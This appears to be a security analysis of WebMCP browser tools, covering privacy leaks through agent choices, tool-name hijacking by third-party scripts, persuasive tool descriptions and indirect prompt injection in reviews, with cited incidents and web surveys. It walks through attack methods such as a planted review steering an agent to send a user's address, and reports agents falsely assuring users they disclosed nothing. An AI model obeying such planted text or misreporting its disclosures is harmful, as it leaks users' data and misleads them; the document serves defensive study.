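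They say the pattern holds for all models and prompt styles, but their own eBay figures for the same model and framework show the opposite, with 28 disclosures through actions and 58 through text. Some of the disclosures were harmless, such as a preference for Bluetooth. Still, a check on typed text alone would have missed most of the disclosures on Amazon. In a small test with 13 of the invented shoppers, adding an instruction not to use irrelevant information raised the rate from about 59 to 86 disclosures per 100 actions.

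An agent's choices can reveal private information even when the user has forbidden disclosure. In *AgentTell* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2026), agents learned a private fact on one website and then completed a task on another. The user had told them not to disclose the user's other accounts or personal details to any website. In one scenario, the agent read that the user belonged to a trade union and later registered them for a community event. The event's site let people register through one of several organisations, including the union, or independently. Agents that knew of the membership registered through the union in 90.3% of sessions. Across 20 such scenarios, six models and 9,760 sessions, agents that knew a private fact revealed it through their choice 61.1% of the time.

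A WebMCP tool could offer the same choice, because a parameter's schema can list its allowed values. A site that wanted to know about union membership could list each union as a value, with "none" at the end. The definition would list ways to register and contain no instructions and no question about the user.

### A tool named finalizeCart

Huang's slides also describe a hypothetical shopping site with a tool named `finalizeCart`. The name could mean that the tool shows the cart for a last check, or that it completes the purchase. A user who only wanted to look at the cart could end up buying everything in it.

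Huang asks who would be responsible. It could be the agent, for failing to infer the right meaning. It could also be the site, which might have a duty to choose unambiguous names and test them with different browser agents, and possibly in different languages. The site might reply that the agent misread a clear name. A user who approved the call could share the blame, but if the dialog showed only `finalizeCart`, they would have faced the same ambiguity.

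It seems best to start with the site, whose developers know what the function does and can correct its name once for every agent. The model has only the definition, and *From Docs to Descriptions* (2026), a study of MCP servers, accordingly describes tool choice as a decision under incomplete information. The agent's developer still bears some responsibility, since an agent that can't tell whether a call will spend money can ask the user first.

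Huang's slide includes an unattributed note, without explanation, that this problem is "not really" a security concern. That is a reasonable view of the example as he tells it, because nobody is attacking anyone and the site just uses a poor name.

It is less convincing if the site chose the name on purpose. The name gives a dishonest shop little new technical power, but it gives the shop an excuse. The shop's records would show that the user's own agent called the purchase tool under the user's login, and it would be hard to prove bad intent from one ambiguous word.

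The December 2025 minutes from the W3C group record a possible remedy, in which sites would label tools with their side effects. A label would make clear what `finalizeCart` does on an honest site, but a dishonest site could write a label as misleading as the name. The same problem arises with a plainly false name, such as `view_cart` for a function that places an order. The model can't check the name before the call, and afterwards it sees only a tool result that the site also wrote.

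### Two identical tools, one better advertised

Promotional wording is easier to study, because researchers can change a description without changing the tool. In *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs* (2025), Faghih, Wang and colleagues took 258 requests from a standard benchmark, each of which a model could satisfy with one simple tool. They gave the model two copies of that tool, edited the description of one, and recorded how often the model called each copy with correct arguments.

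Faghih and colleagues first had to control for the order of the descriptions. When the two descriptions were identical, GPT-4.1 used the first copy correctly in 80.2% of cases and the second in 13.6%. The small open model Qwen2.5-7B used the first in 76.7% and never used the second. The researchers therefore ran every case in both orders, 516 in all. The table shows some of the results. Percentages can add up to more than 100% because a model could call both copies.

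| Added to one copy's description | GPT-4.1: edited / original | Qwen2.5-7B: edited / original |
|---|---|---|
| Claim to be the most effective, with advice to call it whenever possible | 78.3% / 10.5% | 66.9% / 8.5% |
| Claim to be the most effective | 79.5% / 18.0% | 58.1% / 18.2% |
| Claim of active maintenance | 79.7% / 18.6% | 47.7% / 27.1% |
| Google named as the developer | 66.7% / 46.5% | 37.4% / 37.6% |
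| Claim of over 100,000 users | 57.9% / 45.0% | 38.2% / 37.8% |
| An example of how to use the tool | 47.3% / 41.9% | 46.7% / 29.3% |
| Six edits combined | 75.6% / 6.2% | 69.6% / 6.2% |

The first row shows the paper's best-known result, a more than sevenfold advantage from one added sentence. But that sentence includes advice to call the tool, which a filter for commands might catch. The second row better tests wording that gives no orders. The claim alone still produced an advantage of more than four to one with GPT-4.1 and about three to one with Qwen. Neither claim had any basis, because the two tools were the same.

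Other models responded differently. OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini used the copy with the first row's sentence in 87.2% of cases and never used the original. When the description combined all six edits, it used the copy in 45.4% of cases and the original in 37.8%. *MCPXKIT* (2025), a toolkit for testing MCP's security, reports success rates above 70% for descriptions that present a tool as the best option.

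Both tools in Faghih and colleagues' test could do the job, so the test doesn't show whether a boastful description would get an agent to call a tool its task doesn't need. The models tested are also from 2025 or earlier, and most had fewer than 10 billion parameters.

The competing tools on a WebMCP page would normally belong to the same site. A travel company might offer one tool that books a flight and another that books it with insurance, and praise only the second. If an agent gathered tools from several open pages before choosing where to buy, it would be comparing rival companies' descriptions.

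### Where marketing becomes manipulation

A description can make a model more likely to choose a tool without being manipulative. Usage examples had this effect on both models, and MCP's guidance recommends them because they help a model use the tool properly.

A better test is whether the description is true. Naming Google as the developer of someone else's tool is dishonest whether a person or a program reads the claim. A claim that a tool is maintained is also either true or false, although the model has no way to check it.

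A claim to be the most effective tool is a harder case because it is usually too vague to be clearly false. Such claims do little harm to shoppers, in large part because shoppers have seen thousands of them and tend to discount them. GPT-4.1 evidently did not discount them enough, so ordinary advertising puffery in a tool description can determine which tool an agent chooses.

One possible rule would exclude text that helps a tool get chosen without describing what it does or when it is suitable, such as a bare superlative, but allow usage examples. This would be sensible for a site's own writers but hard to enforce with a filter, since a phrase such as "fastest delivery" is both a boast and information that the user may want.

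Faghih and colleagues doubt that training models to be less sensitive to wording would be enough, because nothing ensures that a description matches what the tool does. They suggest giving agents evidence of how a tool has behaved in past use, collected by a trusted third party or a decentralised system. Agents could use this record to spot a false claim, but a new shop would not have one.

### What changes when nobody sees the form

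Websites did all of this to people long before agents arrived. They ask for phone numbers they don't need, label buttons confusingly and claim to have the best prices. *Do Phone-Use Agents Respect Your Privacy?* (2026) tests agents on such patterns, including a "Priority Scheduling" section that asks again for the user's phone number. Websites can also collect too much data from agents without WebMCP. Cheong and colleagues used ordinary forms, and a dress shop could add a question about pregnancy to its search page.

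But a person filling in that form would see the question and learn something about the shop from it. Cheong and colleagues cite earlier research showing that people can often recognise excessive requests and skip the field or abandon the form, although their own study did not test people. In a tool call, the question appears only in the tool definition and the answer only in the arguments, so unless the agent displays them, the user sees only a page of dresses.

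Long forms also take people longer to fill in, which gives a shop some reason to keep them short. An agent can fill in twenty fields almost as easily as two, and it may have read the user's mail or calendar earlier in the day.

Users also can't depend on the agent to report what it disclosed. In 34.5% of the sessions in which Shahriar and colleagues found a leak, the agent's final answer falsely assured the user that it had revealed no personal or account information. *PrivWeb* (Zhang, 2025) reports that users in a 15-person study often misunderstood what web agents do with their data.

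Cheong and colleagues argue that even asking the user to approve the finished form has limited value. By then the agent has read the sensitive material and filled in the fields, so the user is confirming a form that looks complete. Huang's dress search wouldn't normally reach that stage, because the agent sends the arguments with its first search, before the user has chosen anything to buy.

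## Tools added, replaced or seen by other scripts and frames

A site may not control every tool on its page. Commercial pages often run code from other companies, many display frames from other origins, and the user may have installed browser extensions. Any of these can affect what an agent finds on the page, even if the site's owner wrote accurate descriptions.

### Four parties on a checkout page

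On an online shop's checkout page, the shop's own code may run beside a script from an analytics company. A payment company's form may sit in an embedded frame with its own origin, and the user may have an extension that compares prices.

| Party | What it can do without WebMCP | What the tool list adds |
|---|---|---|
| The shop | Change anything on the page and use the customer's login on its own site | A direct way to describe functions to the agent and ask it for data |
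| Third-party script | Read and change the page, record typing, send requests with the customer's login | It can register tools, list and run the shop's tools, or take a name before the shop does |
| Frame from another origin | Show its own content and exchange messages with the page, but not read it | With the shop's permission, it can offer tools |
| Extension | Read and change pages on the sites the user has opened to it | It can find and run tools, including those in frames |

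WebMCP gives the analytics script little new power over the shop's page. A malicious version of the script could copy a delivery address as the customer typed it, with or without WebMCP. But WebMCP also gives the script a channel to the agent, which may hold information from other sites.

Shops that have never used WebMCP could have the same problem. By default, a top-level page has permission to register tools, and so does every script on it. During Chrome's trial, sites have to sign up first. If browsers later switch the feature on everywhere, a shop's analytics script could offer tools even if the shop offers none. The shop could prevent this with a Permissions Policy, a list of the browser features that a page and its frames may use. Under the community group's draft, *WebMCP*, `registerTool` fails with an error if the policy rules out the "tools" feature.

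Extensions have the widest reach of the three outsiders, but the user chose to install them. Klepper and Beaufort link to an example extension that finds and runs tools across a page's frames, whatever their origin. In April 2026 a participant from the WebExtensions Community Group asked whether extensions should also be able to offer their own tools to the browser or to websites. The W3C minutes record no answer. If websites could receive these tools, a site's own chat assistant would read descriptions from software that the site's developers know nothing about.

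### Taking over a tool's name

Lee and colleagues also tested two attacks in which a third-party script took over one of the site's own tools. In both, the agent calls the tool it would have called anyway.

In a registration race, a hostile script registers a tool under the name of one of the site's tools before the site's own code does. Only the earlier registration takes effect, so the agent sees only the hostile version. In a swap, the site registers its tool normally, but the script removes it and registers a hostile tool under the same name before the agent has called the original.

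| Attack | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Average success | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Registration race | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 17% |
| Swap | 100% | 100% | 82% | 94% | 18% |

Both attacks also succeeded every time against the older GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Lee and colleagues conclude that newer models alone are unlikely to solve the problem. This seems right, because a model that is given one tool named `checkout`, without the code behind it, has little basis for avoiding it.

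The low completion rates make the attacks look easy to notice. The hostile tool sent the data to the attacker but didn't do what the genuine tool does, so the agent usually got stuck at the first of its three steps. By contrast, the agents completed most tasks under the main description attack.

However, Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the low rates result from how they built the hostile tools. An attacker who knew what the genuine tool returns could make the hostile tool return a convincing success message, and the agent would carry on. The customer might still find out later, because a fake message would not place the order. But a script with the same access as the page could also pass the order on to the shop's server, and then everything would appear to work.

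The 100% result shows how reliably a script can redirect an agent's call, but it is weaker evidence of how much harm WebMCP adds. On the checkout task, the agent handed over an address and a payment method, which a hostile script could also have taken from an ordinary checkout form. The added danger is that a replaced tool could extract information the agent had brought from another site, which the four tasks did not test.

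The paper also reports a composite attack, with 61% success and 85% of tasks completed. The method section describes it as taking over a tool's name and adding a commanding description, but the results table labels it as a description plus `readOnlyHint`. The figures are close to those for the description alone and far from those for the race or the swap, so they are weak evidence about the effect of combining replacement with persuasion.

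### When the swap has to happen

Lee and colleagues then varied the moment of the swap.

| When the script replaced the tool | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Before the agent started | 100% |
| After the agent listed the tools, before the model chose one | 0% |
| After the model chose a tool, before the agent called it | 0% |
| After the first call | 0% |

They conclude that the replacement must happen before the agent first calls the tool. That isn't sufficient, because the replacements in the two middle rows also happen before the first call, and both rows scored zero. The results better fit a stricter condition, that the hostile tool must be on the page when the agent first lists the tools.

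This makes the 94% success rate in the main experiment hard to explain. According to the paper, that experiment differed from the first row of the timing test because the script waited for a preset trigger while the agent proceeded normally. But if the trigger came after the agent had listed the tools, the timing test results imply a success rate of zero.

The two results would be compatible if the trigger came before the agent first listed the tools, or if the agent listed them again after the swap. The paper doesn't describe the trigger in enough detail to decide between these explanations. Although the paper calls the whole family of attacks "Mid-Session Tool Injection", its evidence is contradictory for replacements made while the agent is working. The evidence is good for replacements that are in place before the agent starts.

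Starting early is not very hard for an attacker, though, because third-party scripts often run while a page loads, and the customer may not ask the agent for anything until later.

### From overwriting to first come, first served

An earlier version of WebMCP made replacement easier because its `provideContext` function let a script overwrite tools that other code on the page had registered. François Beaufort of Google filed this as issue 101. Brandon Walderman explained the original reasons for the function, then proposed removing it and its companion, `clearContext`. The group agreed on 5 March 2026, with no objection recorded in the W3C minutes.

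The *WebMCP* draft dated 11 April no longer includes either function. In that version, `registerTool` throws an error if the page already has a tool with the same name. A script can remove a tool only through an `AbortSignal`, a cancellation signal that the registering code supplies when it creates the tool. The May draft keeps both rules.

The ban on duplicate names stops a script that runs later from overwriting the shop's tool, but it doesn't stop a hostile script from registering `checkout` first. The shop's own registration would then fail. A careful shop could catch the error and investigate, but the agent would get no warning.

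The swap is harder under these rules because the hostile script must control the cancellation signal. Code that creates a signal can keep its controller in a private variable, where other scripts normally can't reach it. Lee and colleagues assume that the attacker can trigger the signal.

A script that runs early enough could also replace the browser's built-in `registerTool` function with its own version, a technique called monkey-patching, and alter each tool as the shop registers it. At the March meeting, Dominic Farolino said he expected monkey-patching to spread if WebMCP gave scripts no official way to list a page's tools. The group agreed to open the functions for listing and running tools to agents outside the browser itself. Any script with the page's origin can use those functions too, so a hostile script no longer has to search the shop's code for useful operations.

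Browser makers' shared tests also cover swaps between listing and calling. One test, on the browser source code search site Searchfox, requires that a program's call to an out-of-date copy of a tool not reach a new tool registered under the same name. Such a rule would produce zeros like those in the middle rows of the timing test, but the paper does not report whether its imitation of WebMCP had one.

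### Why an origin does not identify the author

Lee and colleagues recommend that each tool receive a permanent internal identifier when a script registers it. The browser would bind this identifier to the tool's origin, its document or frame, and the source of the registering script. The agent would check the identifier before each call instead of relying on the tool's name.

A tool's origin alone would not help against the attacker in the researchers' experiments. A third-party script runs under the shop's origin, so any tool it registers carries that origin too. The browser would receive two registrations of `checkout` from the same origin and have no basis for choosing between them. The researchers tested a defence that rejected a second registration from a different origin, but the agent's client program simulated the separate origins in that test.

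For this reason, the source of the script is the most important part of their recommendation. In the May draft, however, a tool belongs to the document, and its record has no field for the script that registered it.

Adding that field would help only partly, because scripts on the same page can interfere with each other in too many ways for a label to separate them reliably. A hostile script could insert new code into the page, or get one of the shop's own functions to register the tool. Many sites also bundle code from several suppliers into a single file, which would give all of it the same source.

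The established way to separate a shop's page from another company's code is to put that code in a frame with its own origin, where it can't read or change the page. This works for a payment form or a chat window, but it is less practical for analytics code, which has to observe the page.

### What frames should share by default

Yoav Weiss opened issue 159, "Protecting tools from 3P scripts in the top-level context", where "3P" means third-party. According to the W3C minutes, the group's discussion of it on 16 April 2026 was almost entirely about frames. Frames are relevant because if a shop keeps a sensitive tool in a frame with a separate origin, scripts in the main page can't reach it unless the browser automatically shares the frame's tools with the page around it.

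Farolino proposed a model based on `postMessage`, the existing function that pages of different origins use to message each other, naming the intended recipient. He left open who should see a frame's tools by default and whether the embedding page should be able to limit who the frame shares them with.

Johann Hofmann wanted an embedded frame's tools to be hidden by default from both the embedding page and the agent. He considered the prompt injection attack on an embedded bank's tools, described earlier, close to a violation of the same-origin policy and thought it would discourage sites from adopting WebMCP.

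Farolino hoped that a site with such tools would take more care over who embeds it, though he wondered whether that was too much to ask. He also argued that an agent is an extension of its user, so an attacker who could trick the user into the same actions could already carry out the same attack.

This argument has some merit, but the history of frames also supports Hofmann. Attackers used to place a site in an invisible frame and trick people into clicking its buttons, a technique called clickjacking. Browsers responded by letting sites refuse embedding, but many sites had to learn to do so, as usually happens when the default is unsafe. Another participant in the meeting made a similar point about WebMCP, predicting that online code examples would often include unsafe settings.

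Weiss also wanted safe defaults, but his would let agents see a frame's tools while hiding them from other origins. Khushal Sagar supported him. This approach would let an embedded booking form work with the user's agent without any special arrangement between the form's supplier and the page around it.

The group resolved to let sites list the origins that may see each tool, using the `exposedTo` option in `registerTool`, and to combine this with a Permissions Policy. The resolution does not specify whether agents should see a tool by default. Chrome has followed Weiss. According to Chrome for Developers (2026), registering a tool exposes it to agents but, by default, not to other websites or cross-origin frames.

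### How sharing works in Chrome

Suppose that the payment company wants the shop's chat assistant, which runs in the shop's own page, to use a tool called `pay_invoice` from the payment frame. Klepper and Beaufort describe the conditions that Chrome imposes:

1. The shop must embed the frame with the attribute `allow="tools"`. Otherwise, a frame from another origin can't register tools at all.
2. The payment company must name the shop's origin in `exposedTo` when it registers the tool.
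3. The assistant must name the payment company's origin, in an option called `fromOrigins`, when it asks for the list of tools.

Without the last condition, any frame with permission to register tools could add its own descriptions to the list that the shop's assistant reads, even if the shop had never heard of the frame's owner. In notes on an earlier Chromium change, reproduced in Mozilla's *[wpt-sync] Sync PR 59599*, Farolino mentions only the tool's own `exposedTo` list as determining what `getTools` returns.

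Listing an origin in `exposedTo` is a large concession because that origin can then both see and run the tool, whether the shop embeds the other site or the other site embeds the shop. Chrome for Developers warns that even a read-only tool can reveal a lot, such as a user's favourite products. It advises sites to share such a tool only with sites they would give the data to directly.

Another shared test, also on Searchfox, covers an attempt to bypass the rules. The embedding page first requests a frame's tools and must receive an empty list. It then builds a fake tool object with the right name, origin and window, and tries to run the frame's tool through it. The browser must reject the call.

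These rules limit what other pages can do, but not what a built-in agent receives. In the May draft of *WebMCP*, the browser gives its agent a snapshot of the tools from every frame in the tab without checking `exposedTo`. Hofmann's bank is therefore still exposed to his attack. The hostile page would grant the bank's frame permission to register tools, and that page's own text would reach the agent along with the bank's tool descriptions. To prevent this, the bank would have to refuse to be embedded or avoid registering the tools when it is inside another site's page.

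The snapshot can also contain two tools with the same name, because names must be unique only within a document. A shop and an advertisement in a frame could both offer `checkout` if the shop had given the frame permission. Under the draft, browsers are expected to tell the agent where each tool comes from, but how well the agent uses this information depends on its developer. ChatGPT avoids much of the problem by leaving out tools that come only from embedded content.

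### Gaps between the rules

Chrome lets the shop decide whether a frame may register tools, but not which other frames it shares them with. A test on Searchfox places two frames from different origins in a page from a third origin. One frame shares a tool with the other, and the page can't see the tool. A payment frame and an advertising frame could therefore cooperate without the shop's knowledge, although frames can already exchange messages.

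In April, Farolino also asked about letting the embedding page restrict a frame's tool list. Weiss saw no immediate use for this but wanted the design to leave room for it.

Sites sometimes disable scripts in a frame because they don't trust its content, but the frame can still define tools through its forms. In August 2026, Farolino reported a request to turn off these form tools wherever scripting is disabled, because a cooperating page with scripts could otherwise run them. He did not oppose the request, but asked for clear criteria for what a document without scripts should be able to do.

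The same feature could cause trouble on a site that publishes its users' posts. If the site's filter removed scripts but kept forms and their attributes, someone could add a tool to the page without running any code there.

An old browser feature, `document.domain`, also weakens the boundaries between origins by letting pages on related subdomains treat each other as the same origin. A browser test for *WebMCP* requires that a document with this feature enabled register no form tools.

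### Trusted tools that later change

Rug pulls, in which a trusted tool later becomes malicious, are possible on websites as well as in MCP. At the April meeting, Hofmann raised the possibility that an embedded site could offer a helpful tool for a time and later use it to poison the context of the agent working on the surrounding page.

Such changes are easy on the web because a browser can fetch new code at every visit. An online shop typically loads its analytics script from the supplier's server, so the supplier, or anyone who breaks into that server, can change the script without touching the shop's own code. The shop can tell the browser to accept only an exact version of the script, but it then has to approve every ordinary update.

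An agent should at least be able to detect that a tool's definition has changed during a visit. Under the May draft of *WebMCP*, the browser copies the description, schema and labels when a script registers the tool, so later edits to the original object don't affect the copy. To change the definition, a script has to remove the tool and register it again, which triggers a `toolchange` event. The event doesn't include what changed, so an agent would have to keep the old list of tools and compare it with the new one.

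A change in what the tool does is much harder to detect. The browser copies the tool's text, but the function can act differently from one call to the next. For example, a tool that looks up delivery times could return accurate answers for months and then start adding instructions for the agent to its results. Its definition would stay the same, so no event would fire and the fingerprints that Invariant Labs recommends for MCP descriptions would still match.

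When Hofmann described the attack, Farolino asked whether limits on `exposedTo` would fix it. Hofmann replied that he wanted the embedding site to be in control. Such limits would let a shop cut off a frame after discovering a problem, but would not help the shop discover it, because the hostile version of the tool comes from the same origin as the helpful one.

Lee and colleagues propose that an agent discard or recheck its plan whenever a page removes, replaces or edits a tool. Before each call, the agent would also confirm that the tool's identifier, owner, schema and labels still match those it used for planning. They did not build this part. It should catch a swap made after planning, but not a registration race, because the hostile tool would already be there when the agent made its plan.

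## Malicious instructions in page text and tool results

A tool can pass an attack to an agent even if nobody has tampered with the tool or its definition. Many honest sites publish text that strangers write, such as reviews, comments and support messages, and a tool that returns this text puts it into the agent's context. Chrome for Developers calls this a contaminated output. Search Engine Journal expects it to affect more websites than malicious definitions will, because the website itself doesn't have to be malicious.

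### One review, from posting to the agent's next action

Suppose an online marketplace offers agents two tools. `get_reviews` returns customers' reviews of a product, and `message_seller` sends a message from the user's account to any seller. The marketplace wrote both definitions, and both are accurate.

An attacker with a seller account posts a review of another seller's kettle. The review begins with ordinary remarks about the kettle and ends with a note to AI shopping assistants. In the note, the attacker claims that a warranty check requires sending the customer's delivery address to the attacker's shop. The marketplace screens reviews for program code and insults, finds neither, and publishes this one.

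Weeks later, a user asks an agent whether the kettle is noisy. The agent calls `get_reviews`, which returns twenty reviews, including the planted one. The agent adds them all to its context, which already holds the user's question, the tool definitions, and perhaps the user's address from an earlier task.

The model may treat the note as another customer's opinion and tell the user that the kettle is rather loud. But if it treats the note as a step in its task, it calls `message_seller` with the address. The marketplace's server accepts the call because it comes from a logged-in customer through a genuine tool, and the attacker receives the address.

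Every program on the site has worked as its developers intended. An agent that compared the tools with stored fingerprints, or checked which script had registered them, would find nothing wrong, because the attacker did not tamper with the tools.

### The same review on the page

Without WebMCP, the agent would read the review on the kettle's page. The attack could work much the same way, with the agent filling in the marketplace's message form instead of calling a tool. But the differences between the two routes could help either the attacker or the defender.

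A tool that returns only reviews leaves out the surrounding advertisements and other sellers' listings, so fewer third parties can put text in the agent's context. Chrome for Developers also recommends limiting a tool's output to 1,500 characters. That would limit the number of reviews, but a malicious instruction planted in one of them needs only a sentence or two.

On a web page, a heading, a star rating and a reviewer's name indicate that a customer wrote a review. A tool can return this information in separate fields and can carry the label `untrustedContentHint` to warn the agent. A tool that instead returns all the reviews as one block of text can lose most of these clues.

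In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) asked models to summarise web pages that contained planted instructions. The models obeyed these instructions more often when they received the page as plain text than when they received a version that kept its structure. This is only indirect evidence about tool results, because the study used web pages.

The user is also less likely to notice a planted review in a tool result than on a page, because the result goes to the model without appearing on the screen and may include reviews from pages the user would never have opened. But having the page open is not much protection, since it can contain hidden text that an agent can still read in the page's code.

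Whether WebMCP makes the planted review more or less dangerous therefore depends on what the tool's developer chose to return and how the agent handles that output.

### Cross-site scripting, and why its remedy doesn't carry over

Security researchers often compare prompt injection with *cross-site scripting* (XSS), an older attack in which someone posts a comment that contains JavaScript. If the site inserts the comment into its page unchanged, every visitor's browser runs the script with the site's permissions. *Prompt injection is becoming the XSS of the web agent era* reports that a UC Berkeley group, which built a defence called Prismata, calls the version aimed at agents "Cross-Site Prompting".

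The comparison describes the attack's route well, since in both attacks a stranger posts something on a trusted site, the site delivers it, and software working for the visitor acts on it.

The comparison with cross-site scripting doesn't extend to the remedy. A site can prevent most cross-site scripting by *escaping* what its users write, which means replacing the characters that would begin a piece of code with harmless equivalents. The browser then displays the text instead of running it. This works because HTML has exact rules about what counts as code, so the site doesn't have to judge what the text means. Escaping the kettle review would leave its sentences unchanged, and an agent could still follow the instructions in them.

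Searching for suspicious phrases, another option for a site, works badly. Nakibly and Babo (2026), in *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, searched for 3,721 phrases typical of prompt injection in a month of posts on GitHub, a site where programmers share code and discuss problems with it. After they removed the output of AI review tools and text by the projects' owners, 123 candidates remained, of which 116 were false alarms. Of these false alarms, 53 were ordinary English that happened to contain one of the phrases, and another 29 were security reports or discussions that quoted attacks.

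Language models did not solve the problem either. Their main study looked for hidden text instead of phrases. Among the items that reached manual review, a model had labelled 1,019 as attacks, and the reviewers confirmed 32 of these. The reviewers also found 11 attacks that the model had put in a milder category.

One confirmed attack shows why malicious instructions are hard to filter. The owner of a small game bot had a coding agent build features that players requested. One player requested a command that would also secretly give that player a million points, and asked the agent not to mention this during review. The request contained no code and didn't tell the agent to disregard anything. To reject it, a filter would need information about what the owner wanted.

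The same-origin policy limits an injected script to the site where it runs, but an injected sentence can affect whatever the agent does next, including on other sites. The sentence is less reliable, however, because a model might not follow it, whereas a browser runs an injected script every time.

### From Bing Chat to browser agents

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) credits injection through tool outputs to a 2023 paper by Kai Greshake and colleagues. They showed that hidden text on a web page could make Microsoft's Bing Chat act against its user, for example by trying to extract personal details in conversation. The attacker still needed the user to fall for it because the chatbot could mostly only talk, but a browser agent can carry out harmful actions itself.

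In August 2025 Brave, a browser company, described an attack on Comet, an AI browser made by Perplexity. Its researchers put instructions in a Reddit comment, behind a spoiler tag that hides text until a reader clicks it. When a user asked Comet to summarise the page, its agent read the comment and went to the user's Perplexity account page, where it copied the email address and requested a one-time login code. It then opened the user's Gmail, read the code, and posted the address and code in reply to the comment. An attacker could use them to take over the Perplexity account.

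The same-origin policy didn't prevent this because the agent, rather than a script on Reddit, carried the text from one site to another. Perplexity's first fix was incomplete, and after publication Brave reported that the company still hadn't fully fixed the problem.

That October, Brave showed that Comet could also obey text too faint for a person to notice in a screenshot. Fellou, another AI browser, could obey even visible text on a page when the user had only asked it to open that page. According to *এআই ব্রাউজার, ওয়েবপেজে লুকানো নির্দেশের ফাঁদ*, a column in the Bangladeshi newspaper Prothom Alo, Brave's researchers called this a structural problem for AI browsers in general, and OpenAI's head of security conceded that it remained unsolved.

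An attacker can also put instructions in a link to a legitimate page, without posting anything on the site. The HashJack attack, which Cato Networks published in November 2025, places them after the `#` sign. Browsers don't send that part of an address to the website, so the site can't filter it, but an assistant that reads the full address receives it. Cato Networks reported that Microsoft and Perplexity had fixed their assistants, while Google regarded the behaviour as intended.

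The closest demonstration to the kettle review involves a coding agent. Nakibly and Babo recount that researchers connected an agent to GitHub through an MCP server and planted instructions in a public issue, a post that reports a problem with a project. The agent read the issue through the server's tool and leaked private repositories. Here too, a genuine tool returned a stranger's text to an agent with access to something valuable.

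Researchers have continued to find such attacks against newer products. In *AI agent security*, Constantin (2026) reports that four teams compromised AI agents in four different ways over ten days in July 2026. The targets included Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser extension. Constantin attributes all four attacks to the same flaw.

### Searching the live web

Researchers carried out all these attacks as demonstrations. Several groups have also searched live websites and public archives for instructions that other people have planted. Khodayari and colleagues and Google both used Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Unit 42 used its company's own monitoring data. Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, a report from the security company Forcepoint, likewise used Forcepoint's data. Nakibly and Babo's study covers only GitHub, but it is the largest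 survey of text that outsiders can post where other people's agents will read it.

| Survey | What it searched | How it found instructions | What it counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khodayari and colleagues | 1.2 billion addresses archived in October 2025, plus results from two search engines for internet-connected devices | 3,963 phrases, then manual checks of grouped matches | 15,387 injections on 11,722 pages |
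| Google | Monthly archives of 2–3 billion pages each, between November 2025 and February 2026 | Common phrases, then its Gemini model, then people | No totals; a 32% rise in malicious cases |
| Unit 42 | Its own monitoring data | Not stated | 12 described cases and percentages by aim, without a total |
| Sewani | Forcepoint's monitoring of public websites | Four phrases, then analysis of the matches | 10 cases |
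| Nakibly and Babo | 142.7 million GitHub issues, code proposals and comments | Text hidden from human readers, then two models and manual review | 2,281 texts aimed at AI, including 43 attacks |

Injected instructions are rare in the two surveys that give a rate. Nakibly and Babo found 16 texts aimed at AI per million items, and one attack per 3.3 million. They put the rate for the open web at roughly 13 per million pages, based on the 15,387 injections that Khodayari and colleagues found. But more than 3,300 of those came from the two device search engines, which Khodayari and colleagues searched specifically for injections. Common Crawl alone yielded 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight affected pages per million. These pages belonged to 285 of the 24.8 million hosts.

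Site operators wrote 80.6% of the injections in Common Crawl. Content such as job advertisements and marketplace listings contained 17.6%, and comments and other user posts contained 1.8%. The kettle review is therefore an unusual case in this sample, although Common Crawl covers little of the large amount that people post behind logins. On GitHub, all 43 attacks were in issues and code proposals, and none were in comments.

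The figures also can't show how many injections would reach a browser agent. About half of those that Khodayari and colleagues found were in HTTP headers, technical information a server sends along with a page. An agent working from the displayed page or a screenshot wouldn't normally receive these headers.

### What the writers seem to want

Khodayari and colleagues sorted the injections by apparent aim. Some injections have more than one.

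| Apparent aim | Injections | Hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system, mostly by making it produce nonsense | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Protect personal information or copyrighted work | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Reveal that a visitor is a bot | 3,096 | 245 |
| Change the task for no clear reason | 2,632 | 121 |
| Promote a product, person or source | 1,521 | 139 |
| Obtain secrets | 13 | 10 |

The paper classes disruption as offensive and protection as defensive, but the two seem to overlap heavily. The sample has only 2,042 hosts, so at least 1,617 must be counted in both of the top two rows. Site owners probably added much of the nonsense to defend against programs that copy their content.

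Google found similar categories: pranks, requests to add context to summaries, attempts to promote a business in AI answers, and text meant to keep AI systems away, which in one case lured them to a page that never finished loading. It found only a few attempts to steal data, and a few sites with commands that would delete the files on a user's machine. Google judged most of these to be the work of individuals running experiments or pranks.

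Unit 42 looks at similar material and concludes that indirect prompt injection is "being actively weaponized". Its strongest case is a page selling "military glasses" at a fake discount. The page contained 24 injection attempts, hidden in different ways, that told AI systems screening advertisements to approve it. Other pages tried to make agents buy running shoes, donate money or send $5,000 through PayPal. Sewani's list includes the same PayPal page, so adding the two sets of cases together would count it twice. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Zscaler, another security company, found sites with hidden text meant to make agents pay in cryptocurrency.

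Some of this looks like real fraud, but the companies' labels exaggerate the rest. Unit 42 rates severity by what would happen if an agent obeyed, so a hidden line telling an AI to delete its database is "critical" even if no agent that reads the page has a database. Unit 42 reports that the most common aim is nonsense output, at 28.6%, followed by data destruction, at 14.2%. The text of its report gives 9.5% for getting past content checks, but the chart gives 5.5%.

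Sewani treats every page author as an attacker, but two of his examples may have innocent explanations. One author asks for an API key, a password that programs use, but also tells AI systems not to reveal "the flag". In hacking contests, the flag is the hidden answer that players look for, so the page may well be a puzzle whose author wanted to stop people solving it with AI. Another author labels the injection "AI funnies". Sewani reads this as cover in case somebody inspects the code, but a joke seems at least as likely.

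The GitHub attacks are more clearly hostile, partly because Nakibly and Babo excluded declared security tests and owners testing their own agents. Of the 43 attacks, 19 were attempts to steal passwords or other secrets from the agent's environment, and 16 were attempts to use the agent for another task, such as rating the attacker's projects favourably. Nine named the target agent's tools or output fields, so the attackers had evidently studied how the project used its agent. WebMCP would make this preparation easier, since anyone who visits a site can see its tool definitions.

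### Are attacks becoming more common?

Chrome for Developers said in June 2026 that attacks on the web were increasing, but gave no figures. The closest support is the 32% rise that Google measured between November 2025 and February 2026.

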